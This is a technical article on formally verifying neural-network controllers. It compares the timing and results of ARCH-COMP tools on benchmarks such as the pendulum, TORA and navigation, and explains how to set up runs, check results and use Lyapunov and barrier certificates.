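For the quadrotor, JuliaReach could prove only a hundredth of the required range in each of six variables. Covering the full initial set with boxes of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, runs, which is over 300,000 years of computing time at ten seconds per run. Larger boxes might also work, but the gap is so wide that improving the enclosure is a better option than splitting the initial set further.

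The variables with the widest ranges are not always the best ones to split. For the unicycle car, JuliaReach split the steering angle into seven parts, although the angle's initial range is only 0.01 wide, and did not split a position coordinate with a range five times as wide. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach made most of its splits in the three position variables, which do not appear on the right-hand side of the plant's equations. These variables influence the motion only through the controller, so splitting them probably helps mainly by tightening the bounds on the network. A user can find the useful variables by splitting one at a time and comparing the widths of the resulting sets.

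### The same robot with two controllers

The navigation benchmark tests whether training can make a controller easier to verify. A robot starts near the point (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle and must be in a goal region around the origin after six seconds. Its two controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so only their weights differ.

The developers trained the first controller with standard reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. For the second, they represented the uncertainty about each state as a set and updated the weights using the whole set. A verifier later does something similar when it passes a set of states through the network.

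| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 boxes | 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | unknown | 7.6 s |
| NNV (2025) | unknown | 405 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | – | 33 s, 225 boxes |

CORA verified the robustly trained controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one, because the standard one required recursive splitting. CROWN-Reach was six times as fast on the robust controller. JuliaReach and NNV verified the robust controller but returned "unknown" for the standard one. An engineer who can still retrain the controller may therefore gain more from robust training than from switching tools.

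CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the standard controller is also safe, so the long running times and unknown results do not reflect a fault in it. The benchmark has only one controller of each type, which is too few to predict how large the effect will be elsewhere. The competition results do not compare other aspects of the two controllers' driving, such as how smoothly they steer. In the ReachNN* experiments, retraining had a side effect on a car's steering.

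In the double-pendulum benchmark, the controller labelled "more robust" violates its property, and the one labelled "less robust" satisfies its own. These results do not establish which controller is safer, because the two properties differ. The more robust controller has to keep all four variables within ±1.5, although they can start as high as 1.3, whereas the less robust one may let them range from −1.7 to 2.

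### TORA in 2019 and 2026

TORA's reach problem also appeared as benchmark 6 in the 2019 comparison of ReachNN, Sherlock and Verisig, so it could be used to measure progress. Both versions have the same plant equations, initial box and goal region, and both allow 10 control periods of 0.5 seconds. Their controllers have three hidden layers of 20 neurons.

It is less clear whether the controllers match. The 2019 comparison lists four types: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, and a mixture of ReLU and tanh. In the competition's description, both controllers have sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, but the results sections label one "sigmoid" and the other "ReLU/tanh", which would fit two of the 2019 controllers. The competition also multiplies the network's output by 11, a factor missing from the 2019 benchmark table. Only comparing the weight files could establish whether the networks are the same.

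The times below therefore compare the same task under similar controllers, not necessarily under the same ones:

| Tool and year | Mixed ReLU and tanh | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| ReachNN, 2019 | 10,032 s | no proof |
| Verisig, 2019 | not supported | 34 s |
| NNV, 2025 | 64 s | 118 s |
| CROWN-Reach, 2026 | 5.9 s | 7.1 s |
| CORA, 2026 | 2.4 s | 4.7 s |
| JuliaReach, 2026 | 0.12 s | 0.15 s |

For the mixed controller, the time fell from almost three hours to about a tenth of a second. The computers differed (a 12-core desktop in 2019 and the 64-core server in 2026), but hardware alone can't explain a speedup of more than 80,000 times. The three 2026 tools in the table also avoid ReachNN's time-consuming sampling of the whole input box.

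The gains are smaller in the sigmoid column. Verisig took 34 seconds, and CROWN-Reach was about five times as fast, CORA seven times and JuliaReach 230 times. NNV was slower in 2025 than Verisig had been six years earlier.

This comparison does not include the ReLU controller from the 2026 competition, because its times aren't comparable with the 7,842 seconds ReachNN took on the ReLU controller in 2019. The 2026 benchmark has 100 neurons in each hidden layer, a control period of one second and a "stay inside" property.

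### How far the results carry over

The benchmark controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers, a thousand neurons, 12 inputs and six control outputs. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about, for example, controllers that read camera images. CROWN-Reach's developers say that its network analysis scales to very large networks, but these benchmarks do not test that claim in a closed loop.

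The tools' developers tuned the parameters and chose the splits. CORA's team adjusted its settings for every benchmark, and JuliaReach's error tolerances range from 10⁻⁹ to 0.5. The 12 benchmarks have stayed the same since 2024, so returning teams have had time to find settings that work. Unlike the competition's linear category, this one has no random problems that the developers have not seen. A new user with a new model has to search for settings, and the published times do not include that search.

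CORA runs in MATLAB, JuliaReach in Julia and immrax in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code. Sasaki and colleagues caution that the efficiency of the programming language affects the running times. The server's many processor cores suit CROWN-Reach's parallel analysis, so its disadvantage on the quadrotor could be larger on a laptop. CROWN-Reach and immrax can also use a graphics card, but the server's published specification does not list one.

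The 2025 and 2026 editions used the same benchmarks and hardware, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much running times vary. CORA's time for the airplane rose from 2.7 to 6.8 seconds, and JuliaReach's time for the robust navigation controller rose from 5.2 to 7.6 seconds. Longer runs varied less, with CROWN-Reach's time for the quadrotor changing by less than 1% and CORA's time for the standard navigation controller by about 3%. A difference of a few seconds between two tools is therefore a poor reason to prefer one of them.

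A dash in the results table means that a tool has no result for that instance, not necessarily that it failed. immrax has results for only six of the 23 instances, and there is no published account of whether its developers tried the others. The results also don't show how tools that did not enter, such as POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0, would have done.

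## Setting up a run and checking what its result proves

A verification result covers exactly the model and property that the user entered, so most of the work lies in entering the right ones and in reading the result correctly. The single pendulum from the ARCH competition is small enough to show each step. Its state is the angle x₁ from upright and the angular velocity x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = 2 sin x₁ + 8T

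A network sets the torque T every 0.05 seconds. The angle starts between 1 and 1.175 radians and the velocity between 0 and 0.2. From 0.5 to 1 second after the start, the angle must stay between 0 and 1.

A sensible order of work is:

1. Write down the plant, the controller with its scaling, the control period, the initial set and the property.
2. Simulate, and look for violations.
3. Run the tool with coarse settings.
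4. If the computed set grows too much, find out whether the plant or the network causes it.
5. Raise the order, shorten the step, refine the network bounds or split the initial set, depending on the cause.
6. Check what the result covers.

### Writing down the model

The fields of a JuliaReach problem definition, as listed on JuliaHub, make a good checklist for setting up a run: the plant with its initial states, the controller, the roles of the variables, the control period, and the processing before and after the network.

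The processing of a network's inputs and outputs is easy to get wrong, because a network often takes inputs other than the plant's state variables. The CartPole controller takes the sine and cosine of the pole's angle instead of the angle itself, so it has five inputs for four state variables. The cruise controller takes five inputs, including a fixed set speed and the distance between the cars, but the plant has six state variables. For the unicycle car, the user has to subtract 20 from each network output.

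Published model descriptions also contain mistakes. In their description of VerticalCAS, Sasaki and colleagues write that the time until the aircraft meet falls by one every second, but their equation adds one. They also list the climb rates required by the advisories as 1,500 feet per second, which is over 1,000 miles per hour, so the unit must be feet per minute. For CartPole, the printed formula gives the pole a moment of inertia of 0.0101, while the parameter list gives 0.0105. Rounding of the pole's mass could explain the difference, but two users could still verify slightly different plants.

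### Simulating first

For the pendulum, the natural place to start is the corner with the largest angle and velocity, (1.175, 0.2). From there the pendulum has the furthest to travel before the deadline and is initially moving the wrong way. With the motor off, it would be at about 1.51 radians after 0.5 seconds. If a closed-loop simulation gives that angle, the controller is probably not connected.

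A constant torque of −0.5 brings the pendulum from this corner to about 1.004 radians at the deadline, slightly too far out. The same torque brings it from the opposite corner, (1, 0), to 0.703. All other starting points end up between these two values, because a larger initial angle or velocity always leads to a larger final angle here. These numbers will also help test the plant analysis later.

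After simulating from the corners of the initial set, the user should simulate from random points inside it. If a run violates the property, the user only has to confirm that run with a narrow enclosure, not analyse the full initial set. If no run violates it, the simulations still give a minimum width for the true reachable set, which the user can compare with the width of the computed one.

### The first run and what to do when the set grows

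The first run can cover just two control periods. JuliaReach's example scripts include a short warm-up run like this, mainly to make Julia compile the code, but it also reveals missing variables and wrong dimensions within seconds. For the full horizon, a tolerance of 0.01 with order 3 in time and order 1 in the initial state is a reasonable start. JuliaReach used these settings to falsify the double pendulum's specification.

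If the result is "unknown", the user should compare the computed set at the end of each control period with the simulated states. If the set soon becomes much wider than the spread of those states, the next step is to test the two halves of the loop separately.

A user can test the plant by replacing the network with a constant control. For the pendulum with a torque of −0.5, the exact range of the angle at 0.5 seconds is 0.703 to 1.004. A sound tool must return a range that contains this one, and with good settings the returned range should be only slightly wider. The user can test the network by computing its output range over the initial set and comparing that range with the outputs at many sampled states. The comparison is worth repeating with a set from a later period, since the network may be easy to bound in one region and hard in another.

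| Observation | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The plant alone grows too much, even from a tiny initial box | integration error | a higher order in time, a smaller tolerance or shorter steps |
| The plant alone is tight from a tiny box but loose from the full one | strong nonlinearity across the set | a higher order in the initial state, or splitting |
| The network's range is much wider than the sampled outputs | loose network bounds | a more precise network method, then splitting |
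| Both halves are tight, but the loop grows | lost link between state and control | splitting, or a tool that keeps the link |

The way the tool checks the property can also cause a needless "unknown". The pendulum's angle has to be below 1 from 0.5 seconds onwards, but a flowpipe segment that ends at 0.5 seconds also contains earlier states. With the constant torque, the angle is falling by about 0.9 radians per second then, so a segment that begins 0.01 seconds earlier contains angles up to about 0.009 radians higher, which could be enough to fail the check. Evaluating the set at exactly 0.5 seconds, if the tool allows it, excludes those earlier states. JuliaReach's developers did this at the deadline of the unicycle benchmark, because the car reaches its goal only at the last moment.

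### How the tools proved the pendulum property

JuliaReach needed more precise settings than those suggested above: a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, order 5 in time and order 1 in the initial state. It also needed the initial set split into 12 boxes of unequal size. The script in JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum* cuts the angle at 1.1 and 1.16 and the velocity at 0.09, 0.145 and 0.18. The boxes get smaller towards the corner (1.175, 0.2), where the smallest is 0.015 by 0.02. A uniform grid of boxes that small would need 120.

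| Tool | Initial boxes | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | no split reported | 0.6 s | verified |
| CORA | no split reported | 4.1 s | verified |
| JuliaReach | 12 | 4.1 s | verified |
| NNV (2025) | 1,400 | 99.5 s | verified |
| immrax, continuous feedback | no split reported | 0.03 s | falsified |

NNV covered the whole initial set with square boxes whose sides were 0.005. Each box took about 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.34 seconds for JuliaReach, so NNV's long total time comes from the number of boxes. Boxes of unequal size might have helped NNV too. One way to find them is to split only the boxes that fail.

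### Why continuous feedback changes the answer

The falsified result from immrax is for the same network and plant. The pendulum misses the deadline when it starts from the upper corner of the initial set. The controller does worse here even though it can react at every instant.

A simple linear controller shows how this can happen:

T = −0.47x₁ − 0.25x₂

Starting from (1.175, 0.2), the pendulum is at 0.996 radians after 0.5 seconds if the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds. With continuous feedback, it is at 1.007 radians and misses the deadline. The sampled controller pulls the pendulum back slightly harder because, between readings, it keeps applying the torque for the earlier state, when the angle or velocity was higher. The benchmark's network may fail for the same reason, although the published results do not establish this.

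A difference this small, 0.011 radians, matters only because the controller barely meets the deadline. A user who has to approximate the timing should check how far the computed set stays from the limit. A proof with a wide margin is more likely to hold after a small change in the model, but only a new analysis can prove that it does.

### Checking a published result

**A smaller initial set.** CORA's results table for 2026 has a tick for CartPole, with an asterisk next to the benchmark's name. According to the text, CORA verified the property only after its developers reduced each variable's initial range to 40% of its original width. The position, for example, starts within ±0.04 instead of ±0.1. With four variables, the smaller set has 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume.

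81 boxes of this size, three per variable, could cover the full set, which would take about five hours on one machine at 227 seconds per box. But CORA proved the property only for the middle box, and the outer ones could be harder to verify or could contain a violation. The benchmark is demanding because the angle, the angular velocity and the position must all stay within ±0.001 from 8 to 10 seconds, and the controller acts 500 times over the 10 seconds.

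The 2026 table and the text below it disagree about immrax's result on attitude control, a benchmark in which a rotating body must not enter an unsafe set within three seconds. The table lists the result as falsified after 0.9 seconds, while the text describes the benchmark as verified. The 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues has the same contradiction. Its closing discussion mentions immrax counterexamples for both the pendulum and attitude control, which supports the falsified result in the table.

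However, neither report gives a starting state for the attitude-control violation, though both give one for the pendulum. The benchmark description may have added to the confusion, because it first states that the system should not reach the unsafe set, and then that the aim is to show that this specification "does not hold". Someone who took "specification" to mean reaching the unsafe set would mark a safe system as falsified. The reports alone are not enough to resolve this, so immrax's result on this benchmark should not count as either a proof or a violation.

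Plots are little help here because the unsafe set restricts all six state variables, and a trajectory is unsafe only if all six are in their unsafe ranges at the same moment. A plot of two variables can show the reachable set overlapping the unsafe set even when the system is safe. But if the two sets are separate in the plot, they are also separate in all six dimensions.

**Benchmarks with the same name can specify different properties.** JuliaReach's online script for the airplane benchmark requires the sideways position to stay within ±0.5, but the 2026 competition allows ±1. An airplane can leave the narrower range while staying within the wider one, so a violation of the script's property would not necessarily falsify the competition's.

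The script for the quadrotor, also from JuliaReach, checks only the last set of the flowpipe. In the competition, the drone has to reach a range of altitudes and remain there. A successful check would prove that the drone is in the range at the end of the five seconds, but it could have left the range shortly before. The competition's description does not specify when the drone must reach the range and begin to remain there. The scripts submitted to the competition may differ from the ones online.

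When JuliaReach cannot prove the pendulum property, its script prints that the property "may be violated" and returns "not verified". This result means "unknown" and is not evidence of a violation. The check itself can cause such a result. In JuliaReach's *Translational Oscillations by a Rotational Actuator (TORA)*, the script encloses the final set in a box and tests whether the box lies inside the goal. The box can extend outside the goal even when the set is entirely inside it.

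The competition's archive is the best place to resolve such questions. For each tool, it stores the code, the outputs and a single script that reruns everything (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026, *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*). Holzinger and Ladner rated all four NNCS tools of 2026 as repeatable, meaning that the code produces the reported results on independent hardware. The rating doesn't rule out a mistake in the code or the model, because a rerun would reproduce it.

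### What can still make a proof wrong

**Rounding.** The mathematics behind the tools uses exact numbers, but computers round. Consider this artificial network:

u = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic, u equals x for every x between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computer rounds the sum to 16,777,216 for all these inputs, so u is always 0. Trained controllers rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. But the example shows that a proof about the exact network does not automatically apply to the program that runs it.

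A verification run needs to account for rounding errors in both the tool and the deployed controller. A tool can account for its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Sasaki and colleagues describe JuliaReach's plant solver as sound and based on interval arithmetic, but they make no such statement about its network step. The deployed controller's rounding error needs a separate bound, which the user can add to the control input as a small disturbance.

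**Bugs in the tool.** Qian and Platzer found soundness bugs in two Taylor-model implementations. A simple test for such bugs is to simulate many trajectories and check that each one stays inside the flowpipe at all times. If a trajectory leaves it by more than the simulator's error, either the tool is unsound or the simulator and the tool are using different models. Wang and colleagues noticed a problem with CORA's quadrotor results this way.

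Checking a result with a second tool gives further assurance if the two tools do not share the critical code. NNV uses CORA for nonlinear plants, so a bug in CORA's plant analysis could affect both. CORA and JuliaReach use different set representations and code, so their agreement on the pendulum is more informative.

The network in the verification file may differ from the one on the device. An export can lose a scaling factor, change the order of the inputs or leave out the last activation function. To catch such errors, the user should run both versions on thousands of states, including the corners of the initial set, and compare the final control values after all scaling. This test doesn't prove that the versions match, because they could still differ between the sampled states. If the deployed network has been compressed to lower-precision weights, it is safer to verify the compressed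 version directly.

A property that holds for the modelled plant can fail for a slightly different one. The pendulum's equation assumes a 0.5-metre rod. If the rod is 2% longer, the coefficients 2 and 8 become 1.96 and 7.69. With the linear controller above, sampled every 0.05 seconds, the angle at the deadline then rises from 0.996 to 1.007 and the property fails.

To cover this uncertainty, the user can add the length to the model as a third state variable that starts between 0.49 and 0.51 and has a derivative of zero. This is better than giving each coefficient its own range, which would include combinations that cannot occur because both coefficients depend on the same length. The user can add friction, which the benchmark sets to zero, in the same way. A force that varies during the run, such as wind, must be modeled as a varying disturbance.

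Sample-and-hold models usually leave out the time the network takes to compute its output, which introduces a timing error. If the computation takes 0.01 seconds of a 0.05-second period, the old torque continues for those 0.01 seconds and the new torque acts for the remaining 0.04. The user can model this delay with two plant steps per period.

### After the time horizon

The pendulum proof covers only the first second, so the pendulum could fall over a moment later without contradicting it. A longer horizon still leaves everything after it unproven, and it takes more computation. One minute would take 1,200 control periods instead of 20, and each would add more enclosure error.

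A flowpipe computed over a limited time can sometimes prove a property for all time. If the computed set at the end of one control period lies entirely inside the set from an earlier one, every trajectory is back in a set that the tool has already analysed. The flowpipe between those two moments then covers all later times as well. This works only if the plant and the controller do not change over time. It also requires a tight enclosure, because a set that keeps growing never fits inside an earlier one.

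Certificates avoid the flowpipe. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and never increases along a trajectory. A trajectory that starts with V at most c therefore keeps V at most c forever. For the pendulum, take a different controller with continuous feedback:

T = −0.5 sin x₁ − 0.25x₂

The plant's second equation becomes dx₂/dt = −2 sin x₁ − 2x₂, which describes an ordinary hanging pendulum with friction. Its energy is a suitable function near the target:

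V = 2(1 − cos x₁) + x₂²/2, with dV/dt = −2x₂²

The derivative of V is never positive, and V is at most 1.249 over the benchmark's initial set, so the angle cannot exceed 1.19 radians however long the system runs.

A barrier certificate only has to separate the initial states from the unsafe ones. It is a function B that is at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set, and no trajectory can take B from zero to a positive value. If angles of 1.2 radians or more are unsafe, B = V − 1.25 works here, because V is at least 1.275 at 1.2 radians. But neither certificate proves that the angle falls below 1 radian within half a second. A flowpipe is better suited to deadlines like this.

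Finding such a function is the hard part for a system with a neural network. SciML's *Policy Search on the Driven Inverted Pendulum* trains a neural Lyapunov function together with a controller. Training does not prove that the conditions hold at every state, so a verifier still has to check them, as in the cersyve benchmark described earlier. Under sample-and-hold, the proof also has to allow for V rising between readings. Holzinger and Ladner's list of 2026 entrants includes PRoTECT, which constructs barrier certificates for polynomial systems without a neural network. The pendulum's sine is not a polynomial, so a user would first have to rewrite or approximate it.
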